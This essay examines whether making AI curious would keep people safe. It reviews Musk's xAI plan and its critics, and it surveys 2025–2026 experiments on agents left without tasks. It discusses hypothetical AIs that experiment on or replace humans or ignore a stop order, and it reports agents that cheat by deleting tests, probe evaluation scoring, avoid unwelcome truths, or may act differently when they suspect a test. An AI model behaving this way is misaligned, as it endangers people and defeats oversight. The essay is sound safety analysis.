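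They are more confident that any drives an AI has will differ from human curiosity. The agents trained on prediction error fit this so far. One kept marking walls because it couldn't predict the marks, which few people would find interesting for long. Language models are less clear because they learn from human writing, much of it by curious people. A model might pick up something closer to human curiosity, or it might only learn to write as curious people do.

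The same uncertainty applies to fun. Scientists still disagree about why humans evolved a sense of humour, so it is hard to guess what kind of training would produce one. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could have something distantly similar, which might make no sense to people. They imagine an AI that likes code that uses little memory, because this once helped it with a goal it no longer has. In a factory, such an AI might keep shortening a scheduling program that already ran well, and its owners would probably assume it was trying to save them money.

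## The plan to make AI safe by making it curious, 2023 to 2026

Elon Musk wants developers to build AI that values discovery for its own sake, because he thinks this would protect people. When he launched the company xAI in July 2023, he said its aim was to build an AI that tries to understand the universe. He thought the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023).

### Why a curious AI might keep people

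In the launch talk, according to a transcript on Readwise, Musk imagined a superintelligence looking over the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system. He thought it would find humanity much more interesting than a world without people, and would therefore keep people around to see what they do next. Musk preferred this to programming an AI with morality, because then someone has to decide whose morality to use.

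Musk gave a longer version of this argument in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that an AI trying to understand the universe must exist to do so, and would therefore want intelligence to survive, spread and take many forms. It would also be curious about where humanity was heading. Musk expects people to end up with less than 1% of all intelligence and doesn't think they could stay in control, so he relies on the AI having the right values. He said these were probabilities, not certainties, and that trying was better than not trying.

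Patel objected that people are also trying to understand the universe, but aren't helping chimpanzees expand. Musk answered that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected areas for them instead. A protected area is still much less than the "age of plenty" Musk had promised.

Musk added that he would tell Grok, xAI's chatbot, not to forget to expand human consciousness. That might help, but Grok wouldn't need this second goal if curiosity were enough to protect people. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Responds to Claims That AI Will Threaten Humanity Like Terminator* quotes a post in which he also listed an appreciation of beauty among Grok's goals.

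The company has since become part of SpaceX as SpaceXAI, and Musk plans to rename it SpaceXSI, according to Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order*. In August 2026 he told employees that AI will inevitably become impossible to control and that SpaceX must therefore build it first. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, thinks this makes no sense. The argument might make sense if whoever builds the first such AI also chooses its values, but the outcome would then depend on choosing them well. A month later, according to TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt*, Musk proposed that leading AI companies test one another's models before release. Such testing could be useful whether or not the models are curious.

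### Schmidhuber's version

Schmidhuber, who built some of the first curious programs, made a similar prediction before Musk. In 2017 he told The Hindu that AIs would be "super interested in us" as long as they didn't understand life and civilisation (*AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us*). According to a podcast description on VoiceRank, he also expects AI scientists to want to protect life.

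He doesn't expect the fascination to last. In *Juergen Schmidhuber*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that AIs would lose interest in life once they understood it. They would be more interested in each other, and most would leave for space, where there is far more sunlight. In an interview with BCG, a consulting firm, he compared people to ants, which most of us find uninteresting but don't try to kill.

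In this prediction, curiosity protects people only in the first stage. After that, their safety depends on the AIs being indifferent and far away. Schmidhuber conceded to The Hindu that humans have exterminated many species by accident. He gave frogs as an example of a less intelligent animal that survives alongside us, but amphibians are among the most threatened groups of animals, largely because people take over their habitat for other uses.

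### Whether people would have to be happy

Scott Alexander replied to Musk that same month in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He argued that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies rarely benefit. He also argued that an AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group for the other half.

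The mathematics of information gain supports Alexander, because it measures how much the agent's beliefs change, not how anyone feels. Each further observation of the same kind also teaches the agent less. Suppose the agent can observe happy or miserable lives, and there are equally many unknown facts about each. It would learn most by dividing its observations equally between them, which would produce Alexander's control group.

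A defender of Musk could answer that there is more to learn from happy, free people because they do more varied things than people who are starving or locked up. But if there were four times as much to learn about happy lives, the best division for learning would be four to one, which would still leave one person in five miserable.

The AI might not need to cause this suffering, since it could study people who were already ill or poor. But it would have no reason to help them unless it learned something by helping, and curing everyone would end that line of research.

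### How long people would stay interesting

Alexander next objects that interest runs out. Scientists have sometimes kept colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats would struggle before drowning.

People may hold an AI's interest for longer than a rat colony does, because each generation brings new music, politics and inventions, which make old observations out of date. Suppose an AI would learn 1 unit of information a year from humanity indefinitely. It could instead clear the Earth for a giant physics experiment and learn 20 units in the first year, 10 in the second, and 20/n in year *n*.

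| Time the AI plans for | From humanity | From the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 50 | 90 |
| 1,000 years | 1,000 | 150 |

An AI would choose humanity over the experiment only if it were patient. This is a better argument for Musk's plan than the comparison with asteroids, but it assumes that only people keep producing new information. If the AI could start a new kind of experiment every 20 years, it would learn about 3.6 units a year and would again have reason to choose experiments over humanity. Alexander suggests that after a thousand years of studying people, an AI might prefer to replace them with intelligent lizards.

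Keeping people alive for now also wouldn't guarantee their safety later. An AI that could learn both by watching people and by dissecting them would watch first, like the patient knowledge-seeker described earlier, which leaves dangerous experiments until last. It would protect people while it didn't fully understand them, as Schmidhuber predicts, but only until it began dissecting them.

### Studying people without leaving them alone

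Alexander also doubts that leaving society intact is an efficient way to study it. An AI might instead dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then run simulations. If detailed simulations took too many resources, it could use crude ones, like the computer game SimCity, whose residents are little more than a set of preferences about traffic.

A good reply is that a simulation can only work out the consequences of what its designer put in, so an AI that misunderstood people would simulate them wrongly and might never find out. Similarly, biologists watch animals in the wild because animals behave differently in cages. Languages, markets and friendships also exist only among people who interact.

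Curiosity about people gives the AI a reason to keep some of them living freely, but perhaps not very many. A random sample of 1,000 people is enough to estimate what share of a population holds some opinion to within about 3 percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 narrows this to about 1 point. These margins are almost the same for a population of a million as for one of eight billion. An AI that wanted general truths about people might therefore be satisfied with a few isolated towns. One that was curious about every individual would want to keep everyone, at least until it had scanned them.

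### When training produces a substitute for curiosity

The discussion so far has assumed an AI that really is curious, but Alexander thinks nobody knows how to make one. Developers can reward an AI for behaviour that looks curious, but many different goals would produce the same behaviour during training. He imagines an AI that discovers Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the icy moons of Neptune, passing every test of curiosity. It might actually want to know everything about every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve this by emptying the solar system, leaving no atoms to know about.

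The two goals can lead to different choices. Suppose a world contains 20 facts and the AI knows 12. It can investigate and learn four more, or destroy the things the other eight are about.

| Plan | Facts learned | Share of remaining facts that it knows |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 16 | 80% |
| Destroy | 12 | 100% |

An AI that wants to learn as much as possible will investigate unknown things, but one that wants nothing to be unknown will destroy them. During training neither could destroy things on a large scale, so both would investigate and their developers would see no difference. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere.

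Alexander also worries that an AI might prefer random noise to people, because noise is more complex by some definitions. He is right about an AI that wants surprise. English has roughly one bit of surprise per letter, so a person talking at normal speed produces about 15 bits a second, and all eight billion people talking at once would produce about 120 billion. A chip that generates a billion random bits a second is not hard to build, and 120 of them would match all that speech. The AI would get more surprise from people if it also watched their faces and movements, but it could always add more chips.

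An AI whose goal is information gain would ignore the chips once it knew they were random, so this danger depends on which measure developers use and whether the AI adopts it. Even a good measure might not lead the AI to value what we value in people. Alexander suggests that the most complicated thing about us might be how our fingerprints form, in which case the AI might grow a trillion fingers in vats.

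### How to train a curious AI

Patel asked Musk about xAI's technical approach to AIs that cheat in training, such as by deleting a test instead of passing it. Musk described debuggers that would trace an AI's mistake or attempted deception to its source, down to single artificial neurons if necessary. He had said earlier that developers would increasingly train AIs by testing their designs against reality, because nobody can fool physics.

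Both could be valuable, but neither would make an AI curious. A working rocket engine shows that the AI that designed it understood engines, but not whether the AI wanted knowledge, money or a way to leave the planet. Patel also pointed out that an AI can be right about physics while lying to people about what it has done, and that scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries. The error rewards and other training methods described earlier come closer to Musk's idea, but he didn't mention them in this discussion.

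Grok's record, which Yudkowsky and Soares discuss in If Anyone Builds It's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, gives some reason for doubt. In 2025 xAI instructed Grok not to avoid well-supported politically incorrect claims, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk complained that Grok was too eager to please. He tried changing its instructions, then planned to train new versions on data without the material he blamed. This is weak evidence about whether training for curiosity could work, because an instruction about political correctness isn't such training. But it shows how far an AI's behaviour can be from what its developers intended, even when the instruction is short and the failure is obvious.

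Mowshowitz writes that xAI's former safety team has left, and that Musk responded by saying safety is everyone's job there. The departures don't refute the plan, but somebody would have to work out how to implement it.

### Other uses for the Earth

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that even if developers succeeded in building an AI that cared about truth above everything else, it would kill us. They reason that happy, healthy, free people need food, land and energy, and are not a very efficient way to turn these into knowledge.

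Musk's best reply, from the interview with Patel, is that the AI would gain very little by removing people. It might get slightly more solar cells and a few more robots identical to the ones it already had, but it would lose everything it could have learned from humanity. Schmidhuber's point about sunlight strengthens this reply. If space offers a billion times more sunlight than the Earth, an AI that left the Earth alone would give up about a billionth of its possible energy. Humanity would then be worth keeping if it supplied more than a billionth of what the AI could learn.

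However, as Mowshowitz suggests, the AI could replace people with many different kinds of robot instead of more of the same. Suppose it would learn 5 units a year from Earth with people on it, and 6 with a thousand new kinds of machine there instead. An AI that only wanted to learn as much as possible would choose the machines, even if Earth were only a small part of its empire. To survive, people would have to be more interesting than anything the AI could replace them with, not just more interesting than rocks.

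Sparing the Earth would also set an AI back much more at first than later. Until it reaches space, all its resources are on Earth, so leaving most of the land and electricity to people might delay its learning about everything else. An AI that could wait would lose little from a short delay, but a competitor might get ahead of it.

A small added preference for keeping people alive could change the result. If the AI valued their survival at 2 units a year, the score would be 7 to 6 in their favour. Perhaps the most sympathetic reading of Musk's plan is that curiosity would be one value among several. Alexander likewise thinks understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the whole plan for safety.

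### What three agents would do with people

AIs that all ask a lot of questions could treat people very differently. The table compares an AI that maximises information gain, one that maximises surprise and one that seeks information only for a task.

| | Information gain | Surprise | Information for a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Studies them, and may experiment on them or replace them | Loses interest if it has a good source of noise | Asks those who know something useful, and otherwise ignores them |
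| Computing power | Uses it to build better models and plan experiments | Uses it to make and record unpredictable data | Uses it while the answer is worth more than the cost |
| Experiments | Chooses those that rule out the most possibilities, and leaves dangerous ones for later | Repeats those whose results it can't predict | Runs those that could change what it does |
| When it stops | Leaves each subject when another teaches more, and stops only when nothing is left to learn | Never, if the noise continues | When more information would no longer improve the result enough |

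Musk's argument works best for the first agent, and only while people are the best available subject to study. The second agent might spare people because they don't interest it, but it could still take their electricity to power its random number generators. It would also have little reason to get better at prediction, because better predictions would leave it with fewer surprises.

The third agent has the clearest stopping point, but that doesn't make it harmless. In Russell's story, the AI that gives everyone tumours wants information only to cure cancer. A factory AI might stop measuring after a week, but the workers' safety during that week would depend on whether it cared about anything besides crates.

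Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be as curious as possible, then tell it to stop if it started dissecting people. An AI whose final goal was curiosity would have no reason to listen. Companies can also use obedient AIs for office work now, so they have a chance to find faults before the AIs become very capable. But developers would have to make the AI want to obey, not just want something that looked like obedience during training. Alexander admits that this problem is no worse for Musk than for anyone else.

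## What language-model agents do when they can choose, 2025 to 2026

Nobody has yet built the AI that Musk and Alexander disagree about, but researchers can already observe what language-model agents do without an assigned task. These agents are language models that act over many steps using tools, such as a program for reading files. A user normally sets the task, but since 2025 several groups have given agents no task or let them choose one.

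### Ten cycles without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each. Each run lasted ten cycles with no pause between them, and the agent wrote a note to itself at the end of each cycle. It could store memories and message a human operator, who answered briefly but could not start a conversation.

Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. Some agents gave themselves a project and carried it out, some ran experiments on their own thinking, and the rest wrote philosophy about what they were.

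| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one run, o3 studied how ants find food and designed a search algorithm in which simulated ants also mark bad routes with a repellent scent. It wrote a program to test the idea and, because it could not run code, found four bugs by working through the program step by step. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by rereading its notes about itself. It recorded the prediction as failed and planned an easier test.

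The instructions called for this apparent curiosity. They described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. An agent with no interest in anything would also have explored if it followed them, so the results can't show that these models prefer exploring to doing nothing. They are better evidence about which subjects each model chooses, because all six had the same instructions and went in different directions. Even so, each model had only three runs, and Szeider used settings that allow little randomness, which tends to make runs of the same model alike.

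None of the 18 agents asked for more abilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. This counts a little against the idea that agents seek power whatever their goals, but these agents had few ways to get anything. They also had no chance to earn money, so the study can't show whether they would have chosen information over money.

### Thirty hours on an island

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how much the prompt matters. Its 13 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, each spent thirty hours on a separate copy of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Every hour the island reset and the agent started a new session, keeping only its files. One of those files told the agent that it was naturally curious, got bored easily and loved exploring.

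The agents climbed hills, built towers, arranged cubes into constellations and bowled with the rock. One made a different picture on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours. Another claimed a record of fifty juggling catches, then realized that the cubes had never really been in the air, so it withdrew the record and tried again under stricter rules.

Cloos and colleagues then ran five more Opus agents with a shorter prompt that didn't describe a curious character. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities, so the description was not what made Opus playful. Even with the description, five GPT-5.5 agents and five Kimi K2.6 agents took up far fewer activities. The GPT-5.5 agents spent much of their time resting or editing their files.

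This is stronger evidence of a disposition in one model than Szeider's runs provide, but the agents with the shorter prompt still got some hints from their setup. They had a file for recording techniques and knowledge, an island full of things to stack and throw, and a program that prompted them to continue whenever they stopped.

The play was also useful. The researchers gave the 13 agents four tasks they had not known about, with an hour for each, and compared their performance with that of 13 newcomers to the island.

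| Task | After 30 hours | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Build more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 succeeded | 2 of 13 succeeded |
| Put objects on the island's highest point | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto that point without climbing | 10 of 13 succeeded | Fewer than half succeeded |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same | About the same |

The model never changed, so the improvement came from the agents' notes. Throwing the rock hard enough produces extra cubes, and when the researchers deleted every mention of this from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two. Notes could also do harm. One agent recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and it never reached a raised platform in thirty hours, although the other twelve agents all found a way to jump up.

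The agents can't have been practising for these particular tasks, but they might have expected knowledge of the island to be useful for something. The scores therefore don't show whether exploring was a goal in itself. The agents also had no other work to do, so they gave up nothing by playing.

### Reading without acting

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models folders of invented office records about a city budget, hospital staffing, a course catalogue and waterway monitoring. Each folder contained unfinished work that an agent could usefully do, such as reviews awaiting a decision. In 1,800 runs the prompt was open, for example "Do what you want" or "You have no assigned task". In another 600 the agent had to write a short summary of the files. Each run lasted up to 50 turns.

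With an open prompt, the agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. A habit of opening files seems a more likely explanation than a strong interest in information. Across all the runs, the agents reread files in 27.3% of turns, though the files never changed unless the agent changed them. Rereading can recover a detail the model has lost track of, but an agent that wanted information, whether as a means or as an end, would have little reason to do so much of it.

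The runs with a task support the same conclusion. The agents wrote something in 86.0% of these runs but read the records in only 50.0%. They read most when they had no use for the records and least when they had to summarise them. An agent that sought information as a means to an end would have done the opposite.

A vague request, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing", changed little for nine of the models, which mentioned some of the unfinished business in 59% of runs and worked on it in 3.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced the tenth model, worked on it in 87% of runs, though in 35% it wrote something that contradicted the records. Most of the ten original models were small or already old by late 2026, so these results may be a poor guide to how the strongest agents behave.

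### Which tasks models prefer

An agent's behavior reveals more about what it wants when doing one thing means giving up another. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models pairs of tasks and required each model to start on the one it picked. Some pairs were a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 20 or 40 words into alphabetical order, or writing 20 or 40 crossword clues. The models were usually more likely to choose the shorter version when the task was tedious than when it was creative, even when the tedious and creative tasks required the same amount of writing. This difference was larger in more capable models.

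The researchers also had the models choose between questions to answer. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from Quora. The researchers created the other 20, which they called "leisure" questions, to prompt the kind of thing that models write when they can write anything. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions, followed by requests to explain a concept or solve a technical problem. The gap between the most and least popular kinds was usually large enough for a model to pick the more popular one about 97% of the time.

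Wang and colleagues describe this as leisure-seeking. But they also found that models prefer well-written questions, and the leisure questions may have been better written than those from Quora. The models' choices fit what they write when left alone, which is some evidence of a stable preference. That preference could be for a familiar style rather than for learning.

All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. By the study's estimates, a model choosing between such a question and a similar one whose honest answer would not be unwelcome would pick the second about 86% of the time. This is discouraging for plans that rely on AI being truth-seeking, although models that are reluctant to tell people bad news may still be willing to learn it.

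In another part of the study, the models had free time, web access and a computer to run commands on. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often made pictures of mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Of these activities, reading the news is the closest to gathering information that nobody asked for. But the sessions lasted at most ten turns, and the models gave up nothing to pursue these activities.

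Developers run similar tests. Wang and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2026 system cards (the documents it publishes about new models) for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos include tests in which the models choose between tasks. The tasks differ in how helpful, harmless, difficult and urgent they are, and in how much agency they involve. These features don't include novelty or learning, so the tests were not designed to detect curiosity.

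A model that prefers one option may not work any harder to get it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), by Zhou and Ackerman, describes a test in which doing well on an essay or translation would bring about an outcome the model had ranked high or low, such as saving 60 giant pandas. According to Wang and colleagues, the outcome at stake had no reliable effect on how well the models did.

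### Asking, investigating and stopping

An agent that wants information as a means should notice when it lacks something important and try to get it. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes replacing an agent's task with "xxxx" partway through while leaving everything else the same. Some responses pointed out that the task was missing but carried on anyway, while others carried on without mentioning it. In Kozachek and Srivastava's open runs, the agent had no way to ask anyone for an instruction, but 32.4% of the time it remarked that it needed one. Szeider's agents could ask, and they sent from 0.7 messages per run for o3 to 8.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.

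None of these experiments required an agent to give something up in exchange for information. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) came closest. It left the complete solution to a task where the agent would probably come across it, and the agent could use the solution with a single command. The ranges below cover three models.

| Kind of task | Runs in which the agent came across the solution | Runs in which it opened or used the solution |
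|---|---|---|
| Jobs at a computer's command line | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| Repairs to software | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| Everyday jobs in apps, such as email | Over 90% | At most 6.3% |

In the app tasks, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b almost always saw a help page which said that a certain command would give the complete solution, but it used the command in only 0.53% of runs. Without this help it succeeded in 40.5% of runs, so a working solution would have raised its chance of success by almost 60 percentage points. Even if the help page had only a 10% chance of being true, trying the command would have raised the expected success rate by about 6 points, so an agent that calculated the value of information would have tried it.

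Some agents may have treated using the solution as cheating. That may explain part of the result, but not easily why agents ignored solutions more often when they also had a file-editing tool. Engländer and colleagues think that agents with such a tool fall back on familiar routines instead of looking around. Agents used the solution more often when they reasoned more. At the command line, gpt-oss-120b used it in 11% of runs with little reasoning and 37% with a lot. Instructions to explore first also improved results on the ordinary versions of the tasks, where there was no solution to find.

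Training on a narrow set of tasks had a cost that a single attempt would not reveal. A model trained only on app tasks completed 44.2% of them at the first attempt, compared with 34.5% for a model trained on more varied work. With ten attempts at each task, the narrowly trained model solved 65.8% and the other 69.0%. The narrowly trained model also used the solution less often. (Engländer and colleagues say that agents lack "environmental curiosity", but the solutions were useful for the task, so the experiment measures information-seeking as a means.)

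Many agents were also bad at stopping. In 80.3% of Kozachek and Srivastava's open runs, the agent wrote nothing and continued until it ran out of turns or time, although it could have ended the run at any time. In just 2.7%, it read at least five of the records and then stopped without writing anything. When the task was to write the summary, DeepSeek V3 finished one run in three turns, while Llama 3.1 8B kept rewriting its summary for all fifty.

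Agents in these offices showed little sign of wanting more access or power. They tried to test the limits of the system in 0.7% of turns, and in most of these they were only reasoning about why some code would not load. More capable agents with difficult tasks may behave differently. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation* of August 2026 that agents in an incident that July seemed mainly to want to understand how their evaluation was scored. Knowing how a test is scored helps an agent do well on it, so if METR is right, the incident is evidence that agents seek information as an instrumental goal rather than out of curiosity.

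### Whether varied answers count as curiosity

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, think that people are too quick to call language-model agents curious. (Schmidhuber is one of the authors.) A trained language model turns the text in front of it into probabilities for the next word. Asking it the same question ten times may produce ten different answers, but the model learns nothing between them. Amayuelas and colleagues would call an agent curious only if it met these requirements:

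1. It predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve during the job because of what it observes there.
3. It chooses actions partly for how much it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. It keeps the improvement after the observations are no longer in the text that it is working from.
5. If nobody has given it a question, it chooses what to investigate.

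The fifth applies only to open-ended work, so an agent can be curious while it investigates someone else's question. Suppose two agents are studying a new material. One thinks of many hypotheses, tests them in no particular order and lists the failures. The other works out what each hypothesis predicts and runs the experiment that will best distinguish between the hypotheses. Amayuelas and colleagues would call only the second agent curious.

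Amayuelas and colleagues find that most present systems don't meet all their requirements. Dai and colleagues' bonus for unusual writing involves no prediction about the world. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves code for the skills it has learned, but it doesn't choose actions in order to learn from them. The AI Scientist and AlphaEvolve do impressive research, but on problems that people have defined. One exception is WorldLLM, which keeps a set of written hypotheses about its environment and looks for observations that they fail to predict. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that it meets the first four requirements.

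One objection is that a language model can learn without changing its weights, because its predictions often improve as it reads more about a situation. Amayuelas and colleagues agree that this could satisfy the first two requirements, but reply that it doesn't make the agent choose actions in order to learn, and that the improvement is lost once the text is no longer in the model's context.

The agents on the island are a harder case. One noticed that blocks went much higher when it threw them while jumping, and guessed that its own speed was added to theirs. It then correctly predicted that a block it threw upwards while falling would not go as high as one thrown from the ground. It wrote the result in a file that survived the hourly resets. This agent seems to have met the first, second and fourth requirements. It is less clear whether the agent chose the experiment because of what it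 expected to learn. When nobody can see how a system makes its choices, Amayuelas and colleagues say only that its curiosity has not been demonstrated.

Their requirements are partly about ability, since a person who can't form new memories would fail the fourth but could still want to know things. The third comes closest to distinguishing an agent that wants information for its own sake from one that wants it as a means. To test for it, they suggest checking whether the agent prefers the more informative of two actions with similar value for its task. The result depends on how the experimenters measure that value. If they count only the immediate reward, an agent that wants information only for later use will also pass. If they include everything the agent could later do with the information, as the formula for the value of information does, a consistent preference for learning more would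 be good evidence of curiosity.

### Three tests that separate means from end

Suppose an agent runs a simulated factory and has to decide which machine to replace. It can also find out why the oven wobbles on Tuesdays, though the wobble doesn't affect output. Experimenters could charge the agent for the explanation, provide it beforehand, or end the task before the agent can use what it learns.

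| Test | Wants information as a means | Wants to know | Wants stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for information that can't affect the task | Refuses to pay | Pays if the price is low enough | Pays if the explanation is entertaining, even if it is false |
| Supply the answer beforehand | Gets on with the task | May look into something else that it doesn't know | May work through the puzzle anyway |
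| End the task before the information can be used | Stops investigating | Continues, and gives something up to do so | Continues until it gets bored |

The agent should have to do or give up something it would rather not in exchange for information. Giving up points may not work, given the results with the pandas, but the finding about tedious work suggests an alternative. Experimenters could offer to explain the wobble if the agent first sorted 20, 80 or 320 words into alphabetical order. An agent that wanted information only as a means to something else should refuse every time, while a curious one should accept less often as the list got longer. An agent that sorted 320 words as readily as 20 might not mind sorting words, or might just accept any offer. Offering useful information for the same amounts of sorting would show whether the amount of work affects the agent's choices at all.

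Giving the agent the answer distinguishes wanting to know something from enjoying the search for it. The agent has to trust the answer, because otherwise even an agent that only wanted to produce more crates would have reason to check it. The experimenters should also put the answer in the instructions, because Engländer and colleagues' agents often ignored solutions they came across while working.

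For the third test, the experimenters should tell the agent that they will delete its notes and that nobody will read its findings. *Social Priors* (2026) describes task choices that include a similar condition, in which no one will read the result. The agent should also be free to stop and do nothing, without a program that repeatedly prompts it to continue.

### How imitation and suspicion could mislead

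A model that gives something up to understand the wobble could be imitating the curious people in the text it learned from. Imitation could also hide curiosity. Developers train models to be assistants, so a curious model might say that it needs an instruction because an assistant would say so.

Experimenters could check for this by describing the agent as curious in some runs and as bored by everything in others. If it gave something up to get the explanation only when described as curious, it would probably be playing a part. If it did so under both descriptions, imitation would be less likely, although training might have given it a character that it plays everywhere. Such a character could be hard to tell apart from a final goal.

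An agent that suspects it is being tested might do what it thinks the experimenters want. It could refuse useless information to look disciplined, or buy it to look interested. It might also decide that nobody would offer useless information without a reason, so the information must affect its score. Buying it would then be a sensible way to try to score higher.

Wang and colleagues argue that such suspicion is a smaller problem for their experiments, because the models had to work on the tasks they chose and it was rarely obvious which choice was right. This argument would be weaker here, since an offer of useless information in exchange for alphabetical sorting sounds like a test. Experimenters could make the offer less conspicuous by placing it among ordinary tasks and using real differences in the work involved.

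Experimenters could also look inside the model. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), Gilg and colleagues searched two models for a pattern of internal activity that predicts which tasks the models will choose, and tested whether strengthening or weakening the pattern changes those choices. Finding a similar pattern that predicts when a model buys useless information could help show whether the model values the answer or is only saying what a curious character would say. But the pattern might also be part of the character, so experimenters would have to check that it stayed the same when they described the agent differently.
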